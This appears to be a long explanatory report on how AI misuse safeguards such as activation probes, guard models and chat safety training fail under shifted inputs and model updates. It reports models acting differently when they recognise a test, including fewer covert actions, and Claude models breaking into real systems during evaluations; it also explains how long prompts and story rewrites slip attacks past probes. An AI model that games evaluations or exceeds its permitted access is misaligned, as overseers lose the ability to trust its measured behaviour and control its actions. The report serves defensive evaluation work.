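The method of Peters and colleagues needs a list of meaningful features, which images and text don't provide. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to train a network to find such features. The network converts an input x into a representation Φ(x), and a final classifier w turns that into an answer. IRM selects the Φ and w with the lowest total error, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment separately. If Φ includes the landscape, the best w will differ between a country where 80% of cows stand on grass and one where 90% do, so the condition favours a Φ that leaves the landscape out.

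That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σ over environments of [error + λ · (slope of the error as w changes)²]

A slope of zero means a small change to w can't reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets how much stability matters compared with accuracy.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit gives the right label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

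| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lost 17 points on familiar data and gained 50 on the test. Removing the colour by hand worked even better, so a company that already knows of an unstable feature should remove it if it can.

This experiment had only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model with any number of them. When the observed data are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, and the network is also linear, IRM finds the best stable classifier only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some combination of unstable features appears to have the same relation to the label in every training environment, and using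 it lowers the training error. Requests can differ in vocabulary, length, language, layout and much else, so a company with two or three sources of data has far too few environments.

The result for non-linear networks is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only stable signals on inputs close to the training environments and every signal on all other inputs. It matches the ideal classifier on all but a tiny share of the training data, so IRM's objective hardly penalises it. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinary classifier, and if the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. Training environments that covered the whole range would prevent this, but ordinary training would then probably do just as well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM chooses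 an invariant classifier that does worse on unseen environments than another would.

These results prove that bad solutions exist, but they don't establish how often training finds them. Still, the company can't treat "trained for invariance" as a guarantee. It can follow this work's advice to collect data from sources that differ in many ways and to record where each request came from.

### Probes for Gemini

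The best evidence on a deployed kind of safeguard comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They deliberately left some kinds of prompt out of training:

| Kind of prompt | In training | Used to set the threshold | In the test |
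|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks; short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless prompts about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks; long harmless prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks; attacks rewritten as stories | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. For the attacks, the researchers put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

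They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the data used for thresholds. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Safeguard | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks in conversations missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
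|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Selected probe, maximum over short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 44.0 |
| Probe trained with a maximum, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
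| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the classifier | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 | 0.2 |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which to weight more heavily. Its "heads" are separate scores that it adds together. On short attacks it performed about as well as the selected probe, so a test without long prompts would have given the company little reason to prefer either.

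No method did best on every shift. The probe that caught nearly all the attacks in conversations and stories also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The attention probe flagged none of those, but only because it flagged hardly any long prompts.

A single overall score can hide such failures. Earlier in their work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks only a fifth of the weight they later chose. With that lower weight, the attention probe missed 92% of long attacks but still got a better overall score than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6%.

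### Why averages miss attacks and maxima cause false alarms

Suppose a probe scores each token and flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. An attack contains 200 tokens that score +2, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a 400-token prompt, the average is +0.5, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, those 200 tokens are 0.02% of the total and the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe misses the attack once the prompt reaches 600 tokens.

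Attention only delays the problem. If each telling token gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary one, the telling tokens have 98% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.1% in the long one. To have half of the total weight in the long prompt, each would need about 4,500 times the weight of an ordinary token.

A maximum avoids this dilution. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a telling stretch scores the same however much code surrounds it. However, each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window scores above the threshold with probability q, and the n windows in a prompt are independent, then

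chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 windows and 63% for a million. To lower the chance to 0.1% for a million windows, the company would have to raise the threshold until q was about one in a billion, and would probably miss more attacks.

Real windows aren't independent, because neighbouring windows share tokens and code from one repository tends to be similar. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 1.2% of long ones. If the short prompts had 1,000 independent windows each, the formula would have predicted false alarms on more than 99% of the long ones. Averaging over ten tokens may help by smoothing isolated high scores, though one probe that used the highest single tokens flagged only 1.9% of long harmless prompts. The formula explains why using a maximum is risky, but measuring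 the problem for a particular probe requires a test on long harmless prompts.

### Asking the guarded model to classify first

Developers can also make a probe's signal more stable by changing what the guarded model is doing when the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin follow the user's message with a short instruction to label the input malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the software then discards the instruction, so the model's reply doesn't change.

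They tested this on three open models, each time with a dataset the probe hadn't trained on. They measured AUC, which here is the chance, as a percentage, that a malicious prompt scores higher than a harmless one. AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where it was already close to the maximum. It improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that pool over many tokens, including those that use attention or take the maximum, usually improved too.

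Asking the model to label the input "A" or "B", without explaining either label, improved the ranking about as much. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the format of a classification task. On Gemma, malicious prompts from different datasets lay in different directions among the activations, and the instruction brought those directions closer together, which is roughly what a stable signal requires. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness as such.

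The instruction is only 29 tokens long and needs no second run of the model, so trying it takes little compute. But the wording has to be tested, because telling Llama only to read the message carefully cut the AUC on one dataset from 83 to 63. The company would also have to choose a new threshold, since a better ranking doesn't set one.

### What the remedies cost

Kramár and colleagues found that training the probe on long prompts worked slightly better than redesigning it. The probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, while the redesigned one missed 3.0%. But training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. A company would pay this each time it trained a probe, including whenever an update to the guarded model required a new one. The extra data did little to help with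 other shifts, since the probe still missed more than a third of the rewritten attacks.

A better design adds almost no compute to running a probe. Finding one takes work, though, and how much it helps depends on how the inputs change. On public datasets where the training and test data came from the same distribution, the plain attention probe did about as well as any. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best one missed 4.8% of long attacks after training on short prompts. However, the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so this probe wasn't developed entirely without them.

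The company could also send difficult cases to a larger model. Such a system, called a cascade, has two thresholds:

- below the lower one, the software passes the request;
- above the upper one, it flags the request;
- in between, a larger model decides.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. At those rates, the company would make between 30,000 and 80,000 calls to a larger model each month instead of a million.

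A cascade helps only if the smaller classifier gives borderline scores to the requests it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose half of the company's 20 monthly misses score just below its threshold, and a larger model catches nine of those ten, so the misses fall to 11. If the other ten score as low as ordinary harmless requests, the larger model never receives them. This would happen to the long attack with an average of −0.999, so a cascade can't fix a probe that averages over a very long prompt.

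The larger model also needs its own test. Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks, Flash missed 6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though bigger than Flash, missed 13%. Kramár and colleagues also advise against deferring requests at random, because an attacker could resend the same request until it got through. They acknowledge that none of their techniques does much against people who adapt to the safeguard.

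All of this evidence comes from one developer's tests of its own probes on one kind of misuse, but the invented company's choice is fairly easy. It limits requests to 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens, so long training examples would be over 200 times shorter than those in the Gemini study and take far less compute to train on. The company should first add these examples to its training data, then check whether its classifier averages over tokens, because the attack in the earlier calculation would still get past an averaging classifier at 4,000 tokens. A cascade would be worth adding if the remaining misses have borderline scores.

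### Guard models that read the policy

None of these remedies helps when the right answer for the same text changes, as it does between garden centres and the public. But the right answer may be stable once the policy is part of the input:

P(Y | request, policy) stays the same even when P(Y | request) changes

Many guard models already take a written policy along with the request, so a company can change the policy without retraining the model. But the model may not follow the new policy. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that models such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma still overfit the policies they learned in training. They varied the policies during training so that the model couldn't rely on memorised ones. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat existing eight-billion-parameter guard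 models on policies it hadn't seen.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on images. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears under several policies. A photograph with nudity in a medical setting might be allowed under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for families. To create the labels, three models described what each image contained, and ordinary software applied the policy to the majority description.

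A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer to both halves of such a pair, so it gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, which may not look disastrous, but it never gets a whole pair right. Song and colleagues therefore also report a score that gives credit only for handling both sides of a change in policy. They trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on some of the policies and held out others:

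| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies (%) | Accuracy, held-out policies (%) | Policy-change score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 0.2 s |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | – |

PolicyShiftGuard was 16 points less accurate on the held-out policies than on the ones it was trained on. People and Gemini did better on the held-out policies, so those policies may have been easier, and unfamiliarity may have lowered PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy by more than 16 points. Gemini was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard on the held-out policies but took about 36 times as long.

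The training has two stages. The first shuffles the order and names of the policies, so that the model has to read them. The second uses pairs in which the same image is forbidden under one policy and allowed under another, and adds a penalty of

max(0, m − (score under the forbidding policy − score under the allowing policy))

where a higher score means "forbidden". If the required margin m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8, even if the model would forbid the image under both. It disappears only when the scores are at least 1 apart.

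The company could easily write such pairs for text. Each would contain the same question about a strong pesticide, once with the public policy and once with the garden centres' policy. Pairs for these two policies wouldn't be enough if the company expected to write a third. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), the score of a policy-reading guard for web agents fell only from about 93% to 90.8% in areas of activity it hadn't trained on. But a new area may be a smaller change than a new kind of rule. When *UniGuard* (2026) added policy texts from one benchmark to its training data, the score on that benchmark's test rose from 64.8 to 70.3, while scores on two other benchmarks improved only slightly. Because the policy is now another input, the company needs to test the classifier on policies it left out of training.

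## Testing a safeguard on inputs unlike those it was built on

The company can use the same method for any change it can foresee but can't bound with a calculation. It has to decide what to leave out of training, and then test the safeguard on that. Developers typically leave out a random share of the data they already have, which can give badly misleading results.

### Why a random split misleads

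Suppose the company collects harmful requests from a hacking forum and harmless ones from its customers, shuffles them, trains on 80% and tests on the rest. Forum members rarely use capital letters. A classifier can get nearly every test request right by checking for capitals, because the test requests come from the same two sources as the training requests. It would then miss a request for malware that uses normal capitalization and flag a customer who types in lower case.

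*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results. The study trained probes on the activations of four language models, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the right dataset up to 96.6% of the time.

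Fomin compared random splits with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which works like this:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that you set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 99.6% with random splits and 91.2% when whole datasets were left out of training. Given one malicious and one harmless prompt, the probe therefore ranked the harmless one higher 0.4% of the time with random splits and 8.8% of the time with datasets left out, which is 22 times as often. Across the four models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

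Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, so Fomin could compare the two methods on each. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the Llama probe classified correctly:

| Dataset | Contents | Official test portion, rest of dataset in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | All malicious | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | All harmless | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5 | 69.1 |
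| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. But in the Enron row, which covers ordinary business emails, the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. At that rate, a million harmless requests would produce 174,000 false alarms.

The results also varied between datasets that look alike. The probe caught 90.8% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of the 400 in HarmBench. When Fomin left both out of training, the detection rate for the pair fell from 71% to 45%. Developers should therefore leave out related datasets as a group, since training on one makes the test on the other easier.

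Fomin had 105,000 prompts but only 17 observations for predicting how the probe would do on the next source of data, one per dataset after merging the smallest of the 18 into a closely related one. If the next source were a random draw from the same pool, the probe would have about a 1 in 18 chance of scoring below its worst result on the 17, which was 42.8%. Even this weak guarantee depends on an unlikely assumption, because new customers are not a random sample from a list of public datasets. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data and removing the directions that identify a dataset. The best of them raised average accuracy by 0.7 points.

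### An entry that failed at PAN 2026

One 2026 task in PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, was to judge whether a language model's written reasoning was safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for this task. The fine-tuned model had a macro F1 score of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, accounts for both misses and false alarms, and weights the two classes equally. A coin toss would score about 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

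The validation data resembled the training data, in which the reasoning averaged 40 to 56 steps in a single language. In the test it averaged five steps and came in more than 15 languages. Other methods fell too:

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Word statistics with logistic regression | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Searching for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

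The two methods that scored highest in validation also scored highest on the test, though in the opposite order, so Condrey overstates the relation between the two columns by calling it inverse. Still, anyone relying on validation would have chosen XLM-RoBERTa and expected nearly twice the score it got on the test.

Condrey did better by splitting the question into two that depend less on length and language: whether the user asked for something harmful, and whether the model refused. Condrey used a language model for the first and written patterns in 22 languages for the second. This method scored 0.640, and a version with more signals took third place with 0.660.

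Some of these failures are easy to predict. In a related task, one feature detected the heading "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of the training examples that the feature was meant to catch and in none of the test examples. Counting how often each feature appears in new inputs doesn't require labels, so the company could do it with its first few hundred requests from garden centres. A feature that still appears may have changed its meaning, though, so the count can reveal some failures but can't rule them out.

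### Leaked benchmarks or harder prompts

A company that buys a guard model can't exclude examples from its training data to use as a test, and may not know what the data contained, but it can test the model on newly written prompts. Young (2025) tested ten public guard models this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, 6.5 points.

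These gaps mix two things. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only ten of the new ones were, so a model that handles harmless prompts well gets a higher score on the public set whether or not it recognises new attacks. This is label shift inside the test. Combining Young's figures for harmful and harmless prompts with those for the two sets gives the share of harmful prompts caught, to within a few points:

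| Guard model | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful caught, public (%) | Harmful caught, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

Qwen3Guard's performance did fall. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth in both, despite a 26-point gap in accuracy. A model can show a small gap between sets because it catches few harmful prompts in either, so a small gap is a poor reason to choose a guard model.

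Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differed from the public ones because Young wrote them to make harmful requests sound legitimate, and people trying to defeat a classifier tend to write harder prompts than the average benchmark contains. In the hardest category, with 28 prompts, the best of the ten models caught only a quarter. Since models from several developers all did badly there, difficulty probably explains much of the gap. Fomin's results also show that a change of dataset can lower a probe's score by 20 points or more when the probe has never trained on the new one. Leakage could still account for part of Qwen3Guard's 57-point gap.

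A third set of prompts, newly written but similar to the public ones in style and difficulty, would help to separate the explanations. If Qwen3Guard also caught 90% of these, leakage would be unlikely to explain the gap. If it caught far fewer, leakage or a narrow fit to the old prompts would be the more likely cause. With about 200 prompts in each set, the test would detect a fall from 90% to 80% four times out of five. A company choosing a guard model has less need to know the cause, because under either explanation the 91% is a poor guide to how the model would handle the new kind of request.

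In Young's study, Granite-Guardian classified only half of the harmful prompts correctly, but it explicitly allowed only 12.5% of them. Its other errors on these prompts were apparently replies without a usable verdict. In 11% of all its replies, it began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. The miss rate in use would depend heavily on whether the surrounding software blocks requests that get no verdict, so the company should test the classifier and that software together.

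### How many cases a test needs

Young's 145 new prompts give a margin of error of about eight points either way. That is precise enough to establish a fall of 57 points, but a company that wants to show a low miss rate needs more prompts.

If a classifier misses a share p of harmful requests, the chance that n independent ones contain no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance is below 5%, a test without misses supports the claim that the miss rate is under p, with 95% confidence. This requires

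n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The number rises if the company wants to allow a miss or two:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Miss rate under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company has to choose a column before it starts. If it adds cases after each miss until the result is good enough, the confidence is no longer 95%. The smallest test is also hard to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% would complete 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time, so a company that expects to pass should run a larger test that allows some misses.

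Every new type of input needs its own sample. Suppose the company tests the classifier on 289 English requests and ten Welsh ones, and it catches them all. Those 299 results support a miss rate under 1% only for a mix that is about 3% Welsh. For Welsh alone, the ten results support only a miss rate under 26%, and testing more English requests wouldn't lower that figure.

If the company tests ten types with 299 cases per type, each claim has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten claims at once, the company needs 528 cases of each type.

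The cases must also be independent. Testers often ask a language model to reword a few requests many times, and a classifier that catches one version will probably catch the others. With 30 requests in ten versions each, and a correlation of 0.5 between the results for versions of the same request, 300 cases are worth

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones. That is too few even for the 5% claim.

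### Testing changes together

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 4,000 tokens of a request. A 3,000-word English document just fits, and so does a short message in Welsh. But a tokenizer built mainly for English may split Welsh words into more pieces, so that a 3,000-word Welsh document takes 7,000 tokens and the classifier never reads the last part. Testing only long English requests and short Welsh ones would not reveal this problem.

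Each additional change doubles the number of combinations. If the company expects Welsh, long documents and requests that come late in a conversation, there are eight combinations, and with ten changes there are 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to test each change alone and then all of them at once. For three changes, that adds four samples of 299 cases each, or 1,196 cases, to the original test. The combined sample includes every pair of changes, but always with the third change present.

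Testing each change separately helps find the cause of a failure. At PAN, the length, the number of steps and the languages all changed at the same time, so the fall to 0.448 can't be traced to any one of them. Testing the changes together is also necessary because new customers usually bring several at once.

### A sepsis alarm at other hospitals

Hospitals have tested Epic's sepsis model, a learned alarm, in many places. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC in outside tests ranged from 47%, which is worse than chance, to 83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's models did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in Epic's own.

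One suspected reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the signal depends on each hospital's prescribing habits and may come too late to be a warning.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and let hospitals tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

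| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one in all four systems, where the old one's AUC ranged from 65% to 84%. Local tuning may explain some of the improvement, but the researchers changed the model and the tuning together, so their comparison can't separate the two. They also tested the model on later patients at the hospital where it was tuned, so the results are not evidence about a hospital that installs the model without tuning it.

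The threshold row is the most useful one for anyone moving a safeguard. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. A good AUC doesn't prevent this, because it measures only ranking.

The last row also matters because the researchers, following Epic's advice, excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30.1% of cases in Michigan, so the alarm caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. Whether this counts against the alarm depends on its purpose, since nobody could have warned the staff much earlier about the excluded patients. But a hospital that sees only the 60% figure will expect the alarm to catch a larger share of its sepsis cases than it does.

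The results also depend on what is counted. The model gives every patient a new score every 15 minutes. If each score is counted separately at the same thresholds, staff would have to review 24 to 69 alerts to find one that came within four hours before sepsis.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

Chat assistants' safeguards also face repeated chances to fail. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates its training. OpenAI explained that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. A test made up of short exchanges would not have revealed this, as with the Gemini probes that missed attacks in long prompts.

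OpenAI has since reported improvements. It claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The most recent figures, in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, come from long simulated conversations about self-harm. An earlier model kept to the safety policies in 86% of its replies, and newer models did so in about 99%.

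If these figures are right, the progress is large. But when 99% of responses comply with the policy, the share of conversations with no violations can be much lower. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a conversation with 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true figure lower than 63%. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the share of conversations with no violations, sorted by length.

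An outside test in October 2026 had less favourable results. Researchers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some in conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The L.A. Times reported in *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that linked parent accounts received only a handful of alerts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered necessary.

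OpenAI disputes the findings and believes that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. According to Business Today, alerts did arrive on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The alerts may depend on an account's history, or the new accounts may not have been fully set up. In either case, the test on new accounts shows that alerts can fail in a teenager's first week, when parents may assume they already work, but it doesn't establish how often they fail for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year.

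### When the model recognises the test

A test account is one way a test differs from real use. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a greater worry for trained refusals than for the company's classifier, which only scores text.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 83%, against 92% for people. A model that can answer this question when asked might not consider it unprompted or act on the answer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when their reasoning treats the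 situation as a test than when it doesn't. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models are probably better at spotting tests.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test cases as tests. Then

measured miss rate = r · (miss rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) · (miss rate when it doesn't)

If the model recognises 80% of the test cases as tests, and complies with 0.1% of harmful requests in those cases and 5% in the rest, the measured compliance rate will be about 1.1%. In use, the rate would be close to 5%. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. The company also can't fix this by discarding the cases in which the model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

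A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test, as happened when Claude models broke into real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

Developers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building the test from real traffic. They take conversations that users agreed to share, remove personal details, cut each one off before the assistant's last reply and let the new model write that reply. The prompts then have the typing errors, odd topics and long histories of real use. But the test still doesn't exactly match deployment, because the earlier replies came from the old model and a tool call may need data that no longer exist.

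A test's error rate also depends on which conversations it includes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its models weren't yet handling well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a test is good for comparing two models because it contains many cases where they might differ, but its error rate would be much higher than the rate across all users.

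The invented company would face the opposite bias. The easiest harmful requests for it to collect are the 980 a month that its classifier flags and its reviewers confirm. If it built a test from those, the classifier's miss rate would be zero, because it had already flagged every one. The company needs harmful requests found in other ways, such as through complaints, through accounts it closed for unrelated reasons, or by having reviewers read unflagged conversations in full.

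## Checking a safeguard after the model or system around it changes

A test result can go out of date even if users keep sending the same requests. Suppose the company replaces the language model behind its assistant. If its misuse classifier is a separate model that reads only the text of each request, its scores and 2% miss rate stay the same. If the classifier is a probe that reads the assistant's activations, every score may change. The refusals trained into the new model may be stronger or weaker than the old model's. The allowlist still permits the same tools, but the new model may format its tool calls differently, so the company should check again that the gate and the program that runs the tools interpret those calls the same way.

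### Artificial noise as a stand-in for an update

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tried to measure how much change a classifier can tolerate. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments using embeddings from two small Qwen models. They then kept the classifier fixed and added artificial noise to the embeddings to simulate a model update.

They used ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUC used above to score rankings. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of toxic comments caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold.

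Noise of size 0.02, which the paper equates with a rotation of about one degree, cut the ROC-AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Yet the classifier's mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8. A linear classifier's confidence depends only on how far an input lies from its boundary, so it can be confident and wrong when noise pushes an input far onto the wrong side. A company that monitored average confidence might therefore not notice that its classifier had stopped working.

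The noise was probably much larger than one degree. The paper's formula for random noise adds a separate error, typically around 0.02, to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. Together these errors have a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper also reports that pushing all the embeddings in one fixed direction lowered the ROC-AUC to around 50%. That is hard to explain, because such a push adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and so barely changes their order.

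Sahoo and colleagues caution that the noise they used may not resemble real updates and that the size of real drift is unknown. Their results are a good reason not to rely on confidence, but estimating the risk from an update requires measuring real updates.

### What real updates do to probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes covered four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or personal data. Duan then changed the models and ran the same probes again. Some of the changes were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others were fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, using either LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

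| Change to the model | Cases | AUC fell by at least 5 points | AUC ended below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The frequency of large drops also depended on the probe's task. They occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from similar but safe ones. New probes trained on the changed models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models usually still contained the signal but represented it differently.

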